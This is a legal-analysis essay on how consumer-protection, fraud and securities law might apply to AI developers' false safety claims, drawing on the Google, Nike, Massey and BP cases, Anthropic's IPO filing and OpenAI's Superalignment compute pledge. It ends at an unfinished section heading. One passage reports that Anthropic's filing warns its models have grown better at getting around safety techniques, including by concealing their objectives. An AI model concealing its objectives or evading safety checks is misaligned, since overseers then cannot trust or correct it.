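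The UCL's ban on "fraudulent" practices does not require the attorney general to prove fraud. The state can win without showing that the company knew the statement was false, that anyone relied on it or that anyone lost money. The False Advertising Law does require that the company knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or could have found out with reasonable care. Any violation of the False Advertising Law also violates the UCL.

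California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. Since 2026, the state could argue that a false statement that violates SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice, and ask a court to order the developer to correct it, a remedy that SB 53 alone does not provide.

Public prosecutors can also collect civil penalties under the UCL of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would be enough to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The total would be far higher if a court counted a violation for every Californian customer who saw a false claim about a popular chatbot. A court might instead count each publication of the claim, which would keep the total small.

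Private plaintiffs have a much harder time suing under these laws. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have been injured and to have lost money or property because of the violation. A subscriber who paid $20 a month, and would have paid a rival instead had the developer told the truth, can plausibly claim to have lost money, but someone who used the free version cannot. The subscriber must also have relied on the false statement, and few subscribers read a system card before paying. Even a plaintiff who meets these requirements can generally get only a refund and a court order, not damages.

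### Google's claim to follow an industry code

The closest federal precedent for a false claim about voluntary commitments is a 2012 case against Google involving Apple's Safari browser. In 2011, Google had settled FTC charges that it misled Gmail users about Buzz, its social network. The settlement order barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices, or how far it "adheres to" or "complies with" any privacy, security or other compliance program, whether or not a government sponsored it.

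Google's privacy page for advertising mentioned its membership in the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code required members to post clear notices of what data they collected and how they used it. According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Google told Safari users that keeping the browser's default settings would have the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookie, a small file that tracks browsing. Google placed the cookie on some of those users' browsers anyway.

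The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012) contained three counts against Google. Two concerned what Google told users about tracking and targeted advertisements. The third concerned the Network Advertising Initiative's code of conduct, which required members to disclose their data practices. The Department argued that Google implied it followed the code by describing itself as a member, and that this implied claim was false because Google had not disclosed the practices at issue.

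Google could legally have left the voluntary code, but it could not keep telling people that it belonged while ignoring the code's requirements. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that announced it was honoring the Seoul commitments but had never published a safety framework. It would be harder to apply to the vaguer parts of those commitments, because the government would first have to establish what they required.

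The case is a weaker precedent than it may look. The government accused Google of violating the 2011 order rather than of a new Section 5 violation, and the order specifically covered claims about compliance programs. The order also allowed fines of up to $16,000 per violation, whereas the FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deception under Section 5. Google settled, so no court ruled on whether it had misrepresented anything.

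Google paid $22.5 million, which the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) called the highest fine ever for violating one of its orders. Google denied liability, and one commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, opposed the settlement because it allowed the denial. The fine was less than six hours' worth of Google's advertising revenue from the year before, which totaled $36.5 billion.

The 2011 FTC order may still bind Google, since FTC orders of that period normally lasted twenty years. The White House and Seoul commitments are arguably government-sponsored compliance programs. If so, Google could face civil penalties immediately for falsely claiming to have kept those commitments, while OpenAI or xAI would first have to receive an order of their own and violate it. Google would reply that the 2011 order was about privacy, and a court might well agree.

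### Nike's statements about its factories

*Kasky v. Nike* concerned a company's statements defending its conduct rather than its products. From 1996, news reports alleged that workers in the factories that made Nike's shoes earned less than the local minimum wage, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper equipment. Nike responded in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It claimed, among other things, that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements for a report by Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who had found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

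Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, alleging that Nike's statements were false. The lower courts dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds. Governments may completely prohibit false commercial speech but have much less power over false statements in a public debate, so the case depended on which kind Nike's statements were. According to *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY*, a case history by the free-speech group FIRE, the appeals court thought a public relations campaign about a company's image called for a different analysis from a product advertisement.

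The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. To decide whether speech was commercial under consumer deception laws, it considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Nike was a commercial speaker because it sold shoes. Its letters to universities went to major buyers of athletic shoes, and Kasky alleged that Nike meant its press releases to reach customers too. He attached a letter in which Nike's communications director encouraged shoppers to remember, "during the shopping season", that Nike led the industry in improving factory conditions. The statements were also factual claims about Nike's own operations, which Nike could check. The court therefore held that they were commercial speech, but that Nike's views on globalization kept full constitutional protection, even in the same press release.

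Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that this handicapped one side of a public debate. Nike's critics could make an honest mistake with little legal risk, while Nike faced near-strict liability for factual errors in its replies. Similarly, an AI developer that fears a lawsuit over every factual error may publish a shorter system card or stop answering its critics.

The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties then settled. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The California Supreme Court's ruling binds California's courts but not those of other states. Kasky had sued on behalf of the public, so Proposition 64 would bar a plaintiff like him today unless he had lost money or property, but it would not bar a suit by the attorney general.

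### Whether a safety document is a claim to consumers

Suppose a developer publishes a framework stating that it tests every model for biological risks before release, but the company has never had such a rule. The framework appears on its website's policy page, and the company cites it in testimony to Congress and mentions it in job advertisements. The statement is false, but the company may not have deceived any consumers.

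The company would argue that it wrote the framework for lawmakers, researchers and recruits, who were not deciding whether to buy a subscription. Few customers will see a framework, let alone read a system card. The truth also would not have changed a self-interested customer's choice, since switching to a rival's chatbot would not protect anyone from a pathogen. This is the company's best argument on materiality, because customers can usually protect themselves from an ordinary unsafe product by choosing another.

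The developer would also have a constitutional argument. A framework is partly a proposal for how society should manage dangerous technology, and even *Kasky* fully protects a company's views on policy. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"*, which criticizes that ruling, argues that the government's special power over commercial speech comes only from the link between the speech and a transaction. A framework does not offer to sell anything, so the developer could argue that this power does not cover it.

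An enforcer could reply that labor practices did not affect the comfort of Nike's shoes, yet the California Supreme Court found that such practices matter to "a significant segment of the buying public". Some customers may likewise refuse to fund a company that is careless about pandemics, even if their own $20 makes no difference to the risk. The FTC's policy of taking consumers' preferences as given also supports this reply.

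The intended audience is also broader than the company suggests. Under *Kasky*, it includes reporters and reviewers who are likely to repeat a message to customers, and a company is not exempt because it also wanted to influence lawmakers. Some buyers read the documents themselves. A hospital about to buy thousands of subscriptions has good reason to ask for the system card, just as a university might have read Nike's letter before ordering shoes for its teams.

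The constitutional argument looks weaker still, at least in California. "We test every model before release" is a factual claim about the company's own operations, and the company can easily separate it from the view that governments should require such tests. The FTC is also limited to commercial speech. In a later policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) cited the factors in its 1988 *R.J. Reynolds* decision. That case concerned a newspaper advertisement in which a tobacco company discussed a study of smoking and heart disease, so a discussion of science can be commercial speech.

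The enforcer's harder task is to prove that the claim reached customers and mattered to them. *Kasky* does not settle this, because the court had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, including that Nike spoke to protect its sales. An enforcer suing an AI developer would want a document like the letter about the shopping season, such as a sales presentation that cites the framework or an internal email that credits the company's reputation for safety with winning a large contract.

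The answer therefore depends on how the company used the document. A system card published on launch day and linked from the product announcement is probably a claim to consumers, as is a framework that the company's sales page cites as a reason to buy. A framework that stays on the policy page is less clearly a consumer claim. California's attorney general would have a better chance of challenging it than the FTC, because of *Kasky* and because California's test does not make materiality a separate element. A blog post that announces a research program and invites scientists to apply is the hardest to fit under either law, unless the company also used the program to sell its products. A document's use can also change. If a company publishes a framework for regulators in March and its sales staff start sending it to customers in June, it becomes a claim to consumers in June.

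These laws can also apply to a company that changes its policy after people have relied on it, though the precedents for this raise separate problems.

### The FTC's position in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has investigated AI developers' claims to users for several years. In 2023, it demanded that OpenAI provide every public statement about what its products could do and every disclosure about their risks, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported. It also asked how OpenAI marketed its products to business customers. In September 2025, the FTC voted 3-0 to order seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they used advertising and disclosures to tell users and parents about possible harms. The orders let the FTC study the industry and do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

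In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It would apply the ban on deception to developers that let people expect accurate answers but train their models toward undisclosed ideological goals. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), these two advocacy groups and a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. But they accepted that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims and "security representations". So even these opponents would presumably let the FTC challenge a false marketing claim that a developer had tested its model.

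The FTC then opened an investigation more closely related to safety claims. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House the day before the confirmation, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). If a signer tells customers that it follows the accord but does not, the FTC could reuse the reasoning from its case about Google and the advertising code.

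On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI replied that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would engage constructively with the FTC. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the coverage.

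The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception claim. Incident records alone could show that a testing failure was dangerous, but to show that a company deceived consumers about its testing, the FTC also needs to know what the company told them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but that is a view about conduct, and a company can release an unsafe product without lying about it. The FTC has not publicly said whether a safety framework is itself a claim to consumers. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on the day of the demands made the more familiar allegation that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

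## Fraud and securities law on promises and statements to investors

Fraud claims, unlike most consumer protection claims, require proof of scienter, meaning that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Scienter is hard to prove, but a victim of fraud can recover compensation for the whole loss, not just a refund, and sometimes punitive damages. Investors can also sue under federal securities law, which does not require scienter when a company misstates facts in the document it uses to sell shares to the public.

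### Promises made with no intention of keeping them

A 2016 California appeal, excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, breaks promissory fraud into six elements:

1. The defendant made a promise about something material without intending to keep it.
2. The defendant already lacked that intention when making the promise.
3. The defendant meant to deceive the plaintiff or draw them into a transaction.
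4. The plaintiff reasonably relied on the promise.
5. The defendant did not perform.
6. The plaintiff suffered damage as a result.

The leading case on proving intent is *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985). Tenzer alleged that someone acting for the company Superscope promised him a 10% finder's fee to get him to reveal a contact's name, while secretly planning to prevent payment. The trial court ruled for Superscope without a trial. The Supreme Court of California reversed but warned that proof of fraudulent intent takes "something more than nonperformance". A plaintiff who shows only that the defendant broke an oral promise "will never reach a jury", according to a passage reproduced in *California Jury Instruction CACI 1902 False Promise*. Without this rule, almost any breach of contract could become a fraud case, even though most people who break a promise meant to keep it when they made it.

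Direct evidence of intent is rare, so the court in *Tenzer* listed circumstances from which other courts had inferred it:

- The defendant was insolvent. An AI developer that pledges money it does not have and cannot raise is in a similar position.
- The defendant hastily repudiated the promise, as a developer would if it announced a testing rule before a summit and dropped it the week after.
- The defendant never even tried to perform. A developer might promise outside testing but never contact a laboratory.
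- The defendant kept giving assurances after it was clear that it would not perform.

In *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), also excerpted by Alexi, an appeal court accepted that a failure to carry out a promise immediately has "some evidentiary value", though that value may be small. In another case in Alexi's collection, the plaintiffs proved that someone had promised to correct a sequence of credits and had not done so, but they lost on this point because the facts were also consistent with a negligent failure to correct a mistake.

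Suppose two developers each promise that an outside laboratory will test every model, and each releases its fourth model untested. The first developer had hired a laboratory, which tested its first three models. The second never hired one and had no plan to. Both broke their promise, but only the second developer's record suggests fraud.

An executive might also make a promise without finding out whether the company can keep it. In *Langley v. Rodriguez* (1898), an agent allegedly promised a payment with no reasonable ground to believe that his company would make it, and the California Supreme Court could not see how he had promised it in good faith. But in *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a California appeals court refused to recognize a claim for a negligent false promise. Carelessness can therefore help prove that a promise was dishonest, but it isn't enough by itself.

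Plaintiffs must also show that they relied on a safety promise, which is harder because developers make most of these promises to the general public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Some of those people may have been employees, who are probably the most plausible plaintiffs. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let a fraud claim proceed from a plaintiff who had moved his family from New York to Los Angeles for a job and alleged that the employer had lied about the job's security and prospects.

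A safety researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of a developer's promise could make a similar argument, and the difference in pay would be a measurable loss. The researcher would still have to prove that the developer never meant to keep the promise. They would also have to show that relying on it was reasonable, which is harder if the developer reserved the right to change its policy. Anthropic openly revised its policy several times and in February 2026 described it as a "voluntary framework".

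### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most prominent attempt to hold an AI developer to promises about its purpose, but no court decided whether the company had broken them. Musk gave $38 million to help start OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission and enriched themselves through a for-profit arm. They disputed this.

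After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI. Jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which concerned the time limit for suing, as reported in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

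The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026), and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Musk's case against OpenAI is a weak precedent for anyone suing over a safety promise. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one did not decide what OpenAI had promised or whether any promise was legally binding. The jury considered breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which are different claims from promissory fraud. Musk had also given money for a stated purpose, which most critics of AI developers have not done.

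The ruling illustrates how a time limit can defeat a claim over a promise that a company abandons gradually. A plaintiff who sues early may have little proof that the company never meant to keep its promise, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. California generally allows three years to sue for fraud, starting when the plaintiff discovered the facts or should have. This limit could affect claims over OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of computing power.

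### What investors must prove under Rule 10b-5

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5 bans materially false statements and half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Private investors who sue under it must show a material misstatement, scienter, reliance, and a loss that the misstatement caused. They must also have bought or sold the securities. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that someone who kept their shares because of a false statement cannot sue under the rule.

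The test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about information sent to shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It must significantly alter the "total mix" of information. The Supreme Court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where a company had denied merger talks that were under way. For events that may never happen, the Court told lower courts to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude.

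An unlikely disaster can still be material, which helps investors who sue over hidden safety problems. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion conceals a flaw in its containment system that has a 2% chance of costing it $500 billion. The expected cost is $10 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. Many investors would want to know about a 2% chance of losing a quarter of their money, though the company could argue that 0.5% is a small share.

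Scienter under Rule 10b-5 means intent to deceive or, in the lower federal courts, at least a high degree of recklessness. Investors must plead it in unusual detail. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the inference of scienter must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation of the alleged facts. Federal law normally keeps investors from obtaining the company's internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so they often depend on whistleblowers or government investigations. If a system card omits a bad result, the complaint needs facts suggesting that executives knew of it, because otherwise a mix-up between teams may look more likely.

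Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of private companies' shares. In April 2025, the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping company Nate, of raising more than $40 million with false claims about its AI. The SEC alleged that human contractors did work Saniger had attributed to automation. A venture fund could also sue under the rule if a private AI developer lied to it about safety tests.

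Buyers of listed shares can prove reliance more easily than buyers of private shares. Under *Basic*, courts presume that the price in an efficient market reflects public statements and that investors relied on that price, so a buyer need not have read a system card. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, which is easier the more generic the statement is. Private shares have no such market, so a venture fund needs evidence that it relied directly on the claim, such as notes from its investigation of the company.

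### What a false safety claim costs an investor

A false claim that a model is safe would normally inflate a company's share price, harming investors who bought at that price and benefiting employees who sold at it. To recover under Rule 10b-5, buyers must connect their loss to the concealed truth, usually by showing that the price fell when the truth emerged.

Anthropic's first day on the stock market shows the difference between losing money and having a legal claim. The company sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An investor who bought at the opening price was down about $14 a share by the close. That was an ordinary market loss unless the fall reflected news that exposed a false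 statement.

Investors who sue over a false safety claim may also have trouble proving a loss, because skipping a test can benefit shareholders by saving the developer money and letting it release its model sooner. Shareholders lose money if the skipped test leads to an accident, a lawsuit or the departure of customers, but that may never happen. A lie about safety could therefore expose the public to serious danger without causing investors a recoverable loss. The SEC could still sue, because it does not have to prove reliance or loss.

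### Codes of conduct, mines and oil rigs

Courts have usually rejected investors' claims that a company committed fraud by violating its own code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics standards while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking them. When investors sued, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled for the company in 2017. It reasoned that such a code is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how employees should behave and does not guarantee that they all do. If codes were treated as guarantees, the court reasoned, every violation could support a securities lawsuit.

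AI developers could compare their safety frameworks to such codes, and the comparison would probably succeed for sentences about "responsible development." It is much weaker for an operating rule, such as a requirement to run a particular test before every release.

Mining and oil companies have had more trouble defending safety claims, especially when they gave investors specific facts. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates that compared well with the industry's. Investors alleged that the rates were false and that the company was hiding serious violations. A federal court in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and the parties later settled for $265 million.

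After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, investors sued BP over its statements about safety. A federal court in Texas dismissed claims over many of the general statements but allowed claims that BP had promoted its new safety management system without disclosing that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer could tell the same kind of half-truth by praising its safety testing without disclosing that the tests do not cover models it uses internally.

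Investors who bought BP shares before the spill argued that BP had understated the risk of a disaster and should compensate them for their losses when it happened. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to let them sue as a class on this theory of damages, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. The same reasoning would be a serious problem for AI investors, many of whom knowingly invest in companies that warn of catastrophe.

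The SEC does not face that problem. In 2022 it sued the Brazilian mining company Vale over statements about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC based its case partly on Vale's sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. The case suggests that a system card could support a securities claim even if its main readers are researchers, as long as investors could be expected to consider it.

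These cases favor investors mainly where a company misstated something specific. They are also easier than most AI cases would be, because a fatal explosion exposed the problem and clearly lowered the share price. Most alleged breaches of AI safety frameworks have had no comparable result.

### Stricter liability when a company goes public

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if this document contained a material misstatement or misleading omission when it took effect. Buyers generally don't have to prove scienter or reliance, and the company is liable even if it was honest and careful. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability if they investigated reasonably.

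Many of Anthropic's new shareholders would have found reliance hard to prove. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors. Few of those investors are likely to have read a filing of about 300 pages. Section 11 would not require them to have read it, but they would have to trace their shares to the offering.

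Section 11 measures the loss from the price paid, up to the offering price. If Anthropic's shares had fallen to $60 by the time of a lawsuit, a buyer who paid the $83 offering price could seek $23 a share. A buyer who paid $111.50 could also seek only $23 and would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 for the rest. While the shares trade above $83, buyers who still hold them have no damages under Section 11.

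The total could still be very large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which implies about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a misstatement caused the whole fall from $83 to $60, liability could reach about $22.5 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic could reduce its liability by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

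Many safety claims are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong. It also held that an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about what it knew or how it reached its view, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

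Suppose a developer writes in its registration statement, "We believe our safeguards adequately protect against biological misuse." Investors would assume the developer had tested the safeguards, so the sentence could mislead them if it had not. One junior researcher's undisclosed doubts would probably not make the statement misleading, because reasonable investors expect some disagreement within a company about an opinion it publishes.

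### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company's structure as "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Because these aims are broad, an investor would struggle to prove that Anthropic had misstated them.

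The description of model releases is more specific. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Red Team, an internal testing group, analyzes each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. It also wrote that it decides case by case whether to develop and deploy models, and that its assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold one. That wording leaves Anthropic considerable freedom, so an investor who bought shares in the offering could not easily claim to have expected an automatic pause at a fixed threshold.

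Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress and affect revenue, and disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defenses against theft, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The filing therefore helps Anthropic against investors who complain that it was either too cautious or not cautious enough.

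About 94 pages of Anthropic's S-1 concern risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company still downplayed the danger quite a lot. An investor could cite chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei gave that estimate publicly, so it was already part of the total mix of information.

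Warning investors about a risk protects a company less when the risk has already materialized. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for reporting no material change in its risks after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". If its researchers had found a serious decline before the offering, the word "may" could mislead investors.

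The warnings also do not excuse a false statement about existing practice. If Anthropic had been releasing models without the Red Team's analysis when the registration statement took effect, investors could challenge that description without proving that anyone lied. Their claim would depend on the final version, which may differ from the October filing.

Shareholders have little power to enforce the safety arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but to enforce the trust agreement, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting power. Sharma notes that they must hold it for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. These limits do not apply to claims under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5, so a small shareholder may be able to sue over a false description of Anthropic's safeguards but not over a failure to maintain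 them.

The filing matters less to people who did not buy shares in the offering. It cannot change what a customer understood from a product page or what a researcher believed when joining the company in 2023. But Anthropic could cite the filing against someone who joins after October 2026, as evidence that it was unreasonable to rely on an unconditional promise to pause.

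## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI also pledged 20% of at least some of its computing power to the work. Less than a year later, OpenAI broke up the team, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that the team had never received most of the promised computing power.

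### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. OpenAI first wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power). It later described the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

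Both versions cover only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not any it bought later. In an interview that month for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He also said the computing power was "not necessarily for this particular team", because another group might take one of the team's methods and run it on a much larger scale.

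OpenAI described the team's work in the announcement as an addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation and bias. A reader would naturally conclude that computing power used for those existing efforts did not count toward the 20%.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. On May 17, Leike wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI confirmed to CNN (2024) that in the preceding weeks it had begun to dissolve the superalignment team and move its members into other research groups. A spokesperson said this would help the company meet its superalignment goals. Chief executive Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

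Kahn (2024) gave the most detailed account four days later in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. About six people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could also ask for extra "flex" computing between budgets, but leadership routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

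OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Most of this evidence is anonymous. Leike complained publicly about shortages, but he did not write that OpenAI had broken the pledge. Still, the accounts are consistent. OpenAI's main reply, in a 2024 letter to US senators, was that the pledge had never been for one team alone, which does not mean that the team got its 20%.

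### How much computing 20% was

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The difference is large. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of capacity running for a year, and that its fleet had grown to 300 units a year later. The table shows how much computing power the company would then owe in a year.

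| What the pledge means | Units owed that year | Share of the 300-unit fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all current computing | 60 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 6.7% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 1.7% |
| The same total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 0.3% or 0.7% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the 60-unit reading, but many people understood the pledge that way. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the team. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could think the pledge included computing power OpenAI would secure over the next four years. Even Wiblin, introducing the interview in which Leike explained the narrower meaning, told listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational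 resources.

The most natural meaning seems to be 20 units every year, because a chip remains usable after a year's work. Similarly, a town that dedicates one of its five buses to the school run for four years has promised a whole bus in each of those years. But companies also buy computing as a fixed number of processor hours, which run out, so OpenAI could defend a reading of 5 units a year.

Leaving most of the computing until the fourth year could even have been sensible. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale, and that the greatest need for computing power would come once OpenAI had built an AI system that could do alignment research itself. In *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Leike said he hoped to have mostly finished that system in about three years. This would explain a small first budget, but not why OpenAI refused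 the team's requests when, as one source told Kahn, the shortage of computing power was holding back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Whether the New Yorker's figure shows a flagrant breach depends on what the pledge meant and what the percentage measures. In the hypothetical example, 1.5% of the 300-unit fleet is 4.5 units, which is less than a quarter of the pledge if it meant 20 units but 90% if it meant 5. If the figure instead means 1.5% of the July 2023 amount, the team got 1.5 units, or 30% of even the 5-unit pledge. If OpenAI counted chips rather than the work they could do, giving the team the oldest hardware would make the shortfall worse.

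Computing power that other groups used for superintelligence alignment would also count toward the pledge. Neither Kahn nor Tech Brew identifies another group that used much, but a court would need OpenAI's records to confirm that none did.

### Whether the pledge was false when OpenAI made it

Even if OpenAI later broke the pledge, that would not by itself make the July 2023 statement false. The promised period also runs until mid-2027, so more than three years remained when OpenAI dissolved the team.

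If OpenAI owed 20 units every year, it fell well short in the first year, assuming the sources are right. If it could leave most of the computing until the fourth year, nobody can establish a breach before mid-2027, and by then keeping the promise may take only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had 3,000 units in the fourth year, for example, even providing all 20 at once would take up only 0.7% of them.

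It is unclear who would use the pledged computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has since broken up two more safety teams, AGI readiness and preparedness. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The representative may not have known the term, and a pledge to work on a problem can continue after a particular team is broken up.

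The better argument that the pledge was false is that OpenAI wrote "we are dedicating", not "we will dedicate", so a reader could reasonably think the company had already set the computing power aside, or had at least worked out how much it was. If it had done neither, the statement was misleading on the day OpenAI published it, and a plaintiff does not have to wait until 2027 to sue. The source who described the missing metrics supports this argument. But people also use the present tense for plans ("we're moving to Paris"), and executives may have settled on a method for calculating the amount without telling the team.

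### Whether it was material

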